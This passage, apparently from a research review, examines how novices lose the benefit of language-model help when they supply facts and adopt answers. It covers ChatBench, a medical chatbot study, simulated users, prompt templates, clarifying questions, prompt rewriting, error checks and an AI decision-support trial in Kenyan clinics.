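In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured some of what the formula omits. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and gave them to online workers who could chat with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They recruited 650 people for the main study, and the dataset, which also includes two pilots, contains 7,336 conversations. Participants answered some questions alone. For the others, half the participants used the chatbot from the start, and half answered alone first and then again with the chatbot.

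When people answered before using the chatbot, it led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. It helped more often than it hurt, but measuring only final answers would have hidden the harm.

These are the results for GPT-4o, with people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
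| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 70% | 85% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% |

With GPT-4o, the interaction gap runs from 7 points in elementary mathematics to 21 in college mathematics. On moral scenarios, users did slightly better than the model alone, though that difference could be chance. The gap was not significant in any mathematics subject with Llama-3.1-8b. Conversation therefore reduced GPT-4o's lead over Llama from an average of 25 points to between 5 and 9.

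The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers tested the model alone. The table shows its scores when it could answer in free text. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, it scored 49% on high school mathematics (with five worked examples in the prompt), 21 points below the people using it. Across subjects and models, letter-only scores differed from the users' accuracy by 21 points on average, and free-text scores by 10.

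Even the free-text score did not predict well which questions people would get right. Across questions, its correlation with users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues estimate that this would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if working through a user made no difference. The score's correlation with users' improvement over their unaided answers was lower still, at about 0.27.

The researchers then had GPT-4o classify what happened in the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user asks almost exactly the original question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. They also looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o alone had answered the question correctly in all 50 attempts. The model gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of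 these users had asked something different from the original question, and often left out crucial information.

So most of the loss in ChatBench came before the right answer reached the user, while in the Oxford study more of it came afterwards. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A mathematics question has one answer, which the user can copy, but the medical models offered several possible conditions at once. ChatBench may also exaggerate the trouble users have in asking their questions, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to imitate a question that someone has only in their head. A student with a homework sheet would often paste the text.

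### Why help disappears at each stage

**Supply.** Novices often don't know which facts matter. In both studies the participants had the whole problem in writing, and many still left things out. A real patient also has to notice the symptoms. Doctors deal with this by interviewing patients. Some Oxford participants made the model's task harder by asking narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions later.

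A model could ask for missing details, but in the 36 model-led sessions of *DigitalCoach*, only 2% of the models' contributions requested information. The models mostly gave instructions. One told a learner to click a button that didn't exist and kept repeating the instruction. Templates and clarifying questions can help novices supply missing details, but only if they know the answers.

Small changes in a user's wording can change the model's answer. Two Oxford participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A novice can't tell that a slightly different sentence would have produced better advice. In two other conversations, the model's response was mainly about one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia".

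If a user's first message leaves out important details, adding them later may not fix the model's answer. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models doing triage focus too heavily on the patient's main complaint and make poor use of the information that follows. In two of the Oxford transcripts, extra details from the user led the model to add wrong suggestions to a correct reply.

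Giving a model more information isn't always enough either. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on questions people asked while carrying out a care procedure. The average error rate was 68% when the models saw only the interaction, 63% when the researchers added the written procedure, and 55% when they also added a handout on postoperative care. One person asked "Do I do it?" while washing their hands. With the procedure available, the model brought up the next step, though it had no sign that the person had finished washing. A novice might easily take that as permission to move on.

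**Adoption.** Novices have trouble telling which of a model's suggestions are right when some are wrong. In the Oxford study, the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were hardly better than a random pick from the model's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

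In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three models, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians judged more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten lay raters are very few, but the pattern fits the Oxford result. Asking novices to be more critical is unlikely to help much if they can't tell what makes an answer good, which is why some designers add an error check or a clear recommendation.

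### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have one model play the user while another gives advice. Bean and colleagues tested this approach by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right care in 57.3%. They were also far more uniform, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. People chose the right care only slightly more often in scenarios that were easy for simulated patients, and the researchers found no relationship between the two groups' success at naming conditions.

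A likely reason is that models are unusually good users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which models acting as users were predictable, cooperative and well organised in what they wrote. A simulated patient like that will tend to mention facts that a person would forget. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression also behave differently from real ones.

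Training on real conversations makes simulators more realistic. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned one on their participants' conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. Its correlation with real users' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8b. Before fine-tuning, the simulator predicted users' accuracy less well than the score each model got when tested alone, which had correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. For Llama, the fine-tuned simulator was therefore only slightly better than testing the model alone, and it required thousands of conversations with real people.

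Simulated users are still useful for finding software faults before a trial, but developers sometimes have no other evidence. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes software that guides patients through clinical flowcharts, with 99.1% accuracy over 37,200 simulated tests. This is good evidence that the software can follow a flowchart once it gets a usable reply, but it doesn't show how often a worried person would give one.

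### Whether newer models close the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data from August to October 2024, and the models they tested are now far behind the best available. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A better model mainly improves the answer stage. It would also help users supply the right information if it asked good questions, and help them adopt the answer if it gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities.

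Tests without users suggest that the newer models still have some of these problems. *EA-Bench* (2026) gives models practical tasks with either full or imperfect instructions. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to buy sleeping pads for a camping trip, and the right number depended on whether to count some that a friend had promised to bring. It decided not to count them, ordered four without asking, and failed. Astra made a similar mistake in another task. Both succeeded with full instructions. These examples don't show how common the failure is. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three sometimes recommended care that wasn't urgent enough.

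No one seems to have published a replication of the Oxford study with 2026 models. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists a trial that compared a chatbot with internet search among 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to be public yet. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists a smaller trial in Lahore, which began in July 2026 and has a target enrolment of 220 people. It compares a standard chat window with an interface that asks clarifying questions before giving advice, then lists possible conditions with their likelihoods and recommends a level of care.

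The Lahore trial is a direct attempt to fix the failures the Oxford team found, though it too uses GPT-4o. Like Google's comparison of two health chatbots, it changes two things at once, so the researchers would have to code the transcripts separately for supply and adoption to find out which change helped.

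## Training, templates and clarifying questions that help novices ask

Novices can lose a model's help by leaving an important fact out of their first prompt. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people with no expertise in AI write prompts and found that they often fail. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) draws on that study and related work to describe beginners who revise their prompts haphazardly, don't know which details to include, and write to a model as they would to a person.

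The chat window may encourage people to write that way. In their position paper *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) point out that prompt boxes began as debugging tools for engineers but now look like messaging apps. Friends can leave much unsaid because they share a lot of background, but a model has only the text and whatever else the software passes along. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend offering suggested inputs and guided steps, though they didn't test these ideas on users.

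Practice with chatbots helps, but mostly on familiar subjects. Thu and Kocaballi (2025), in *From Prompting to Partnering*, interviewed eight everyday ChatGPT users, seven of whom used the now very old GPT-3.5. One who often asked about code had learned to name the programming language, which reduced irrelevant answers. Another asked about aerospace engineering, which was unfamiliar to them, and said of the reply: "It looks really, really comprehensive... but I can't evaluate if it's actually accurate." Knowing what to put in a prompt depends partly on knowing the subject, so lessons in prompting can only partly help novices.

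### One request in four forms

Designers can teach the user, provide a form, have the system ask for missing facts, or have software rewrite the prompt. Suppose a man who has never grown anything asks, "Why are my tomato leaves turning yellow?" His plant is in a pot with no drainage holes, he waters it every day, and the oldest leaves changed first. An experienced gardener would suspect too much water, but the man doesn't know that any of these details matter.

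| Method | What the man does | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Takes a short lesson, which tells him to give some background and say what he wants | "I'm a beginner with one tomato plant on my balcony. Its leaves are turning yellow. Give me the likeliest cause and one thing to try." |
| Form | Fills in boxes for the plant, the container, how often he waters and which leaves changed first | "Tomato, in a pot with no drainage holes. Watered daily. Oldest leaves yellow first. What is wrong?" |
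| Clarifying questions | Sends his question, then tells the system how often he waters and whether the pot drains | His original question, plus "every day" and "no, there are no holes" |
| Automatic rewriting | Sends his question and sees only the answer | "List the nutrient deficiencies that turn tomato leaves yellow, and recommend a fertiliser." |

After a lesson on prompting, a novice writes a tidy prompt about tomato plants that still doesn't mention water, because the lesson didn't cover plants. A form for tomato questions works because someone who understands tomatoes chose its fields. Clarifying questions work if the model asks for the relevant details.

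The rewriting software has only the sentence the man typed, so any detail it adds about his pot is a guess unless it also has his earlier conversations or other records. Rewriting may still improve the answer by making a muddled request easier for the model to process.

| Method | Cost to the user | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Time before the first task, and some effort on every task after it | People return to old habits, or never learn which facts matter in the subject |
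| Form | Filling in boxes every time, even for a simple question | People avoid the form, or it has no box for the fact that matters |
| Clarifying questions | At least one extra exchange before a full answer | People overlook the questions, tire of them or can't answer them |
| Automatic rewriting | Almost none at first, but possibly more corrections later | The software changes the request without the user noticing |

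### Forms and checklists

People who use a form for a while might go on to write better prompts without it. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes*, in a graduate robotics course at EPFL in Switzerland. For two practice labs, they randomly assigned 26 student volunteers to a structured interface to ChatGPT and 32 to ordinary ChatGPT. In a third lab, everyone used ordinary ChatGPT. Each lab had 75 minutes of programming, with a short test before and after.

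In the structured interface, students first chose whether they wanted to understand, write or debug code, then filled in blanks specific to that purpose. The software combined their entries into one prompt and sent it to the model.

The researchers analysed the second and third labs and found no significant difference between the groups in programming scores or learning. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary).

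Students wrote a larger share of clear requests for code while they had the form, but once it was gone, their prompts were no clearer than other students'. Even the temporary improvement is uncertain, because it was the only significant result among at least six comparisons of this kind. Its p-value was 0.036, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the form had no effect.

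The form also seems to have put students off. Of those who had it, 46% sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of the others. Afterwards, 60% wanted to use only ChatGPT, 12% only the form and 20% both. The most common reason for preferring ChatGPT was that the form added nothing. Few students complained about filling in several sections, so a shorter form might not have been much more popular. Some who liked the form wrongly believed that its model had been trained on the course, so an interface can raise people's trust in the answers without making the answers better.

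Because of this lack of transfer, the results of an uplift study that gives people a form may hold only while they have the form.

A form can also take far more time than it saves. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues had 12 people from a university build two web pages each with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one about fantasy creatures and one about alien planets. Participants used an ordinary chat box for one page and a guided form for the other. In the form, they gave a short description of the project, then answered multiple-choice questions that Gemini wrote for that project. The questions covered when people would use the page, its tone, its main functions, what should stand out and what to avoid. The software turned the answers into a prompt.

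The whole task took 15.6 minutes longer on average with the form (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.9), though participants typed about 24 fewer words when asking for revisions (7.9 to 55.7). Most people can type 24 words in about a minute, so the form was a poor choice for anyone in a hurry.

Eight of the 12 participants still preferred the form, and ten said it made them think harder about what they wanted. The preference is weak evidence, because coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time. Seven participants complained about the time the form took, and four about repeated questions. Most of the group already used AI tools a good deal, and beginners might value the guidance more.

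The most favourable result for a written aid comes from Ghosh, who compared three kinds of prompt on ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok. The first was a short raw prompt, the second followed a checklist covering the model's role or rules, the context and the format of the answer, and the third told the model to ask up to three questions before it began. Ghosh and two colleagues ran eight tasks in summarising, explaining, planning and coding, for 72 trials in all. They scored each answer out of 8 and counted tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

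| Prompt | Average score | Average exchanges | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist prompts were longer, but they used fewer tokens overall because a specific request often got a shorter answer.

These scores probably overstate how much a checklist would help a novice, because the researchers supplied the details in the checklist prompts themselves. One raw prompt asks only for a holiday plan in Europe, while its checklist version specifies seven days, two adults, a budget of about $2,500, art, vegetarian food and no driving. In a coding task, the raw prompt asks for code "for user input", while the checklist version asks for a Python program that checks whether a piece of text reads the same backwards.

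A traveller knows his own budget and may need only a reminder to "give context" to mention it, but the same reminder wouldn't lead the man with the tomato plant to mention drainage. The study had no outside users, and the people who ran the prompts also scored the answers, so they may have favoured the version they expected to do better.

The same problem can affect an uplift study that gives novices a template. If an expert has written the important facts into the template, the study partly measures the expert's knowledge. Researchers should therefore include the template's full text in their report, or at least say who wrote it and which facts it contains.

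### Teaching people while they work

Training can be as short as a page of tips or as long as the four-hour course in the biology laboratory trial. It can also happen while novices work. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two tutors that trained students this way in a graduate robotics course at EPFL. Both tutors ran on GPT-5 and could use the course materials.

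The *prompt-refinement* tutor checked whether each prompt was clear and whether the student was trying to understand something. If a prompt fell short, the tutor gave brief feedback and suggested two better versions. It answered only when the student sent a good enough prompt. The *Socratic* tutor replied with open questions meant to lead students to the solution themselves, without correcting their prompts.

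Students used their assigned tutor in three labs over six weeks, and 66 of them took part in the last lab. Then 52 students used the same chatbot, without the tutoring, in a three-week project.

In the first lab, the Socratic group did 0.8 standard deviations worse at programming, but the groups did not differ significantly in the later labs. In the third lab, the Socratic group's test scores improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than the other group's. Some of this may have been catching up, because they started that lab 0.52 standard deviations behind and finished only about 0.2 ahead.

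The two groups wrote similar prompts in the third lab but differed in the project. There, the researchers classed 13 of the 29 students from the Socratic group as asking well-formed questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 from the prompt-refinement group. So answering a tutor's questions may have improved students' later prompts more than having their prompts corrected.

A likely reason is that the prompt-refinement tutor let students skip the work. In the third lab, students pasted 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged. They still rated it more highly than the Socratic group rated its own tutor, both for learning and for help with writing useful prompts. Evaluators who judge prompt training by asking participants whether it helped could easily pick the wrong method.

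The study had no group with plain chat in the labs, so it doesn't show that either tutor was better than no tutor. Students also chose whether to use the chatbot in the project, so the groups may have differed by then in ways that randomization would have prevented. A tutor that withholds the answer may suit a robotics student, whose goal is to learn, but it would be a bad design for someone who needs help quickly, such as a person deciding whether to call an ambulance.

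Any improvement from the form in the 2025 study was gone after two labs, while some effect of the Socratic tutor seems to have lasted into the project. Students' longer exposure to the tutor could explain this difference just as well as the method could.

### Systems that ask for missing facts

A system that asks questions decides which facts matter, so the user only has to notice the questions and answer them. Even that can go wrong, as Sayres and colleagues found while developing their health chatbot for Google. They interviewed 33 people in three rounds before the trial with 130 participants.

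In the first round, ten people tried one chatbot that answered at once and another that asked at least four questions before answering. Eight preferred the one that asked questions first. In the next round, the chatbot gave longer answers and put its questions in the middle or at the end. Only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider", so the researchers moved the answer into its own column.

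A simple calculation shows how much the placement of a question can matter. Suppose the model's best guess about the tomato plant is right 60% of the time, and right 90% of the time if it knows how often the man waters. If every user answers the question, accuracy rises to 90%. If only one user in ten answers, it is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%

The question is equally good in both cases. If the advice were the same for every variety of tomato, a question about the variety would be useless, however relevant it sounded.

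In the trial, the tuned chatbot asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. When people asked what was causing a symptom, their conversations averaged 5.0 turns with the tuned chatbot and 3.3 with the ordinary one, and much of the difference came from users answering questions. Conversation length didn't differ significantly on other health topics.

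Lay users therefore told the chatbot more about themselves. They rated it higher than the other chatbot for helpfulness and tailoring, found its questions more relevant, and thought it understood their goals better. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would use next time. These are only ratings, so it is unknown whether the extra information led to better advice.

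Too many questions can also annoy people. Thu and Kocaballi showed six of their interviewees a mock-up of a chatbot that asked reflective questions, and one worried that it would ask too many.

Models also differ in how well they use the answers. In Ghosh's trials, clarifying questions raised Claude's average score from 6.00 to 7.38, slightly above its checklist score. Grok's rose only from 5.38 to 5.50, because its final answers sometimes strayed from the task even after relevant questions. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which simply telling models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse. They tuned their own chatbot to ask such questions. A designer who relies on a one-line instruction should test whether it helps.

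### How automatic rewriting can override the user

Automatic rewriting is the easiest of the four methods for users, who may not know it is happening. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured what users can lose from it. Their experiment ran in December 2023, so the models are old, but its design separates the effect of a better model from that of better prompts.

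The researchers asked people to recreate a picture with one of OpenAI's image generators, and analysed results from 1,893 participants. Each had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt first, which was the default in OpenAI's programming interface. Software then scored how closely each image resembled the target.

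People with DALL-E 3 and no deliberate rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, a small gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out where it came from, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts again on DALL-E 3. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity score, the gain splits into two parts:

Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

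Giving the old prompts to the new model had an effect of 0.0084, and the prompts that people wrote once they saw what the new model could do added 0.0079. So about half of the benefit came from users changing their prompts. The new model's users wrote prompts 24% longer than those of the DALL-E 2 group, and the extra words were as descriptive as the rest. They learned to do this by trial and error, without training. The longer prompts showed no significant benefit when run on DALL-E 2, so they helped only with a model that could follow them.

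When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, the newer model's advantage over DALL-E 2 fell by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%), to 0.0069. The true reduction may be larger, because the researchers couldn't completely switch off rewriting in the group meant to go without it.

The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning. Suppose the target is a plain white mug on a grey table, and someone types exactly that. A rewriter that aims for attractive pictures might add steam and morning sunlight. The image generator can't distinguish these additions from the user's words, so it draws them too. Because the added text is hidden, the user tries to remove the steam by changing a prompt that never mentioned it, and learns very little from trial and error.

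Copying a picture is an especially hard test for a prompt rewriter, since almost any detail it adds makes the result worse. Someone who just wants a pretty picture of a mug might be glad if the rewriter added steam. Rewriting is riskiest when the user has a specific need that the short prompt doesn't fully express, as novices asking for advice usually do.

Software could show people the new prompt and mark what it added, but they may approve the rewrite without much thought. The robotics students, for example, pasted half of their tutor's suggestions unchanged. It may be better to turn each uncertain addition into a question. Agarwal and colleagues built a form that comes close to this, because it writes the final prompt from the user's choices.

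Researchers who study a product that rewrites users' prompts should save both the text the user typed and the text the model received. Otherwise they may blame a novice for a mistake the software made.

### Do better models make prompting support unnecessary?

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the wording of prompts matters less than it used to. In the robotics labs with GPT-5, how students wrote their prompts was not significantly related to their programming scores. In the web design study with Gemini 3.1 Pro, people thought the pages they made in an ordinary chat box matched their intentions as well as those they made with the form. Products are also taking over some of the work of clarifying requests. Agarwal and colleagues note that Claude increasingly asks a follow-up question when a request is ambiguous.

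These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The average difference in how well the pages matched people's intentions was 0.08 points on a five-point scale, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.8, so the true difference could be large in either direction. The participants in both studies also knew something about the task or about AI tools, and such people may need the least support.

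Raw prompts, however, had the lowest average score on all three services that Ghosh tested, though the facts added to the other prompts exaggerate the difference. The failures of GPT-5.5 and Astra on imperfect instructions also suggest that the quality of a prompt matters. The way people ask may matter more for learning than for finishing a task. In the labs with GPT-5, Brender and colleagues found that students who asked well-formed questions aimed at understanding improved more than average on the tests, but there were only eight such students.

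Better models will probably reduce the need for lessons in phrasing and for general checklists, but people will still need help to supply the facts, even if more of that help comes from the model itself. If a man asks why his plant's leaves are turning yellow, a better model can make sense of a clumsy sentence, but it can't know how often he waters the plant unless it asks or he tells it. He might upload a photo, but that could show the pot and the yellow leaves without showing that he waters the plant every day.

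If a new model asks good questions in plain chat, an interface that asks questions will seem to add less when compared with plain chat than it did in an older study, even if its questions are as useful as before. Researchers can account for this by recording how often the model in plain chat asks for missing facts.

Testing the claim directly would require giving novices the same tasks with an older and a newer model, each with and without support. If support added 20 points with the older model and only 5 with the newer one, the claim would be mostly right for those tasks. None of these 2026 studies made that comparison.

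## Error checks between the model's answer and the novice's action

A model can have every fact it needs and still give an answer that a novice won't recognise as wrong, so some designers add an error-checking layer.

Suppose the man with the yellowing tomato plant decides to feed it. The dose on his fertiliser label is 5 ml per litre of water. His watering can holds 10 litres, so he needs 50 ml, but the model's answer is 500 ml. Several kinds of check might catch the error.

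| Check | How it could catch the mistake | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executable test or rule | A program multiplies the label's rate by the size of the can and rejects 500 ml | Any mistake that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Comparison with sources | Software finds the product's label and shows that the answer contradicts it | An error in the source, or a label for the wrong product |
| Second model | Another model works out the dose and gets 50 ml | A mistake that both models make |
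| Repeated answers | The same model answers five times and gives 50 ml in four of them | A mistake the model makes nearly every time |
| Confidence display | The screen shows that the model is only 55% confident | Wrong answers with high confidence |
| Check on the action | Camera software detects that he is measuring out too much, or has picked up the weedkiller | Anything out of view, and any mistake in the instructions he is following |

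All of them could miss the more basic mistake of feeding the plant when it may not need it. The plant probably has too much water, but nobody told the system that the pot has no drainage holes.

Rules work well for cases that someone foresaw. Penda Health, which runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees for some common conditions into its medical records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, with help from other quality improvements. But the rules couldn't cover the variety of patients who came in, and diagnosis remained a weak point.

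A confidence display is useful only if its numbers are *calibrated*, meaning answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Even then, the novice has to decide what to do with an answer marked 55%. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either. *Who Does What?* (2026) found that models produced explanations of similar quality for opposing decisions, often in the same or similar words.

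Repeating the question catches occasional slips but can make a persistent error look more certain. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, independently, and the software takes the majority answer. The majority is right 68% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance, which is worse than using a single answer.

### Two models can share an error

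A second model may not give an independent opinion, because models often learn from similar text and may have the same gaps. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 30 wrong, and the software warns the user whenever their answers differ.

| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors that the second repeats | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| First model's errors that the software flags | 21 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
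| First model's right answers that the software flags | 21 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| Questions on which the models agree | 58 | 88 |

The pair of models with shared errors agrees much more often, so a novice would probably trust it more, but comparing the two models' answers misses four out of five errors. A designer who reports only how often two models agree could pick the worse pair. A better test is to collect questions the first model is known to get wrong and count how often the second repeats the mistake.

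Models from different companies may share fewer errors, but the designer still has to measure the overlap. A check with access to different information, such as the fertiliser label, may be more useful than a third model.

### How many false alarms a check can afford

Catching errors is only part of what matters, because someone has to act on the warning, and some warnings will be false. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. A checker flags 80% of the wrong answers, which is 24, and 10% of the right ones, which is 7. Users repair half of the flagged errors and abandon a quarter of the flagged right answers. They gain 12 right answers and lose 1.75, so accuracy rises from 70% to 80.25%. As a formula,

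A′ = A + (1 − A) · d · r − A · f · b

Here A is the accuracy before the check and A′ is the accuracy after it. The checker flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right answers, which is the false-alarm rate. Users repair a share r of the flagged wrong answers and abandon a share b of the flagged right answers.

| False-alarm rate | Share of warnings that are correct | Final accuracy |
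|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| 10% | 77% | 80.25% |
| 30% | 53% | 76.75% |
| 50% | 41% | 73.25% |
| 68.6% | 33% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 28% | 66.25% |

The check stops helping at a false-alarm rate of about 69%, but it is probably less robust than that, because the calculation assumes that people respond to every warning the same way even when two out of three are false. In practice they may stop paying attention to warnings, which is known as *alert fatigue*. If users ignored half of all warnings, the gain at a false-alarm rate of 10% would drop from about 10 points to 5. If they instead became less sure of themselves and abandoned half of the flagged right answers, the check would stop helping at a false-alarm rate of 34%.

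A check that helps with one model can also lower accuracy with a better one. Suppose the new model is right 95% of the time and the checker is the same, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 100 answers, the checker flags 4 of the 5 errors, and users repair 2. It also flags 9.5 right answers, and users abandon about 2.4 of them. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.6%. With these users, the check lowers accuracy once the model's own accuracy passes about 94%, so designers should test the check again whenever they upgrade the model.

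The formula weights every mistake equally. A check that makes users lose several right answers about flower names could still be worth having if it stops one person from mixing dangerous chemicals.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a health worker in Nairobi heard a whoosh in a baby's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult, a tool at Penda's clinics that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the defect.

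She and the other people who use the tool in the studies below are clinical officers, trained clinicians with three years of study and a year of supervised practice. They can examine a patient and judge whether a warning makes sense. A parent at home could do neither, so the results don't show how well the same check would work for novices.

AI Consult runs in the background of the clinic's electronic medical record. Whenever a clinical officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medication, GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns a colour.

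- *Green* means no concerns. A tick appears.
- *Yellow* means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- *Red* means a serious safety concern. The clinician has to view and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can still reject the advice.

Penda took several attempts to reach this design. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. For the new version, Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

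From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

During the first month, clinicians had some training but no active encouragement. They left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as the comparison group. The software recorded alerts for that group without showing them. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Managers also showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers' and praised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at about 40%.

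| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction with active support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

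These reductions are relative to the comparison group's error rate. In percentage points, the tool with active support lowered diagnostic errors by about 5.5 and treatment errors by about 7. The published figures imply that the comparison group's error rates were roughly 35% for diagnosis and 57% for treatment.

Active support probably accounts for some of the improvement after the first month, but Penda also made the tool faster and refined its instructions during that month. Chance may have contributed, since the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. Visits were longer with the tool, typically lasting 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

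The doctors still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. A clinician may know that a green rating means only that the software found nothing wrong, but a novice could easily take it as proof that the diagnosis is correct.

Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. The researchers suggest this may be because a language model had also assessed the notes as the clinicians wrote them. Revising notes until GPT-4o flags no more problems may improve GPT-4.1's ratings more than a doctor's. An evaluator who uses similar models as checker and judge could therefore overestimate the benefit.

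Fewer errors in the records should make patients healthier, but this is harder to show. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial, followed patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a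 smaller effect.

In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds that a clinician's treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it.

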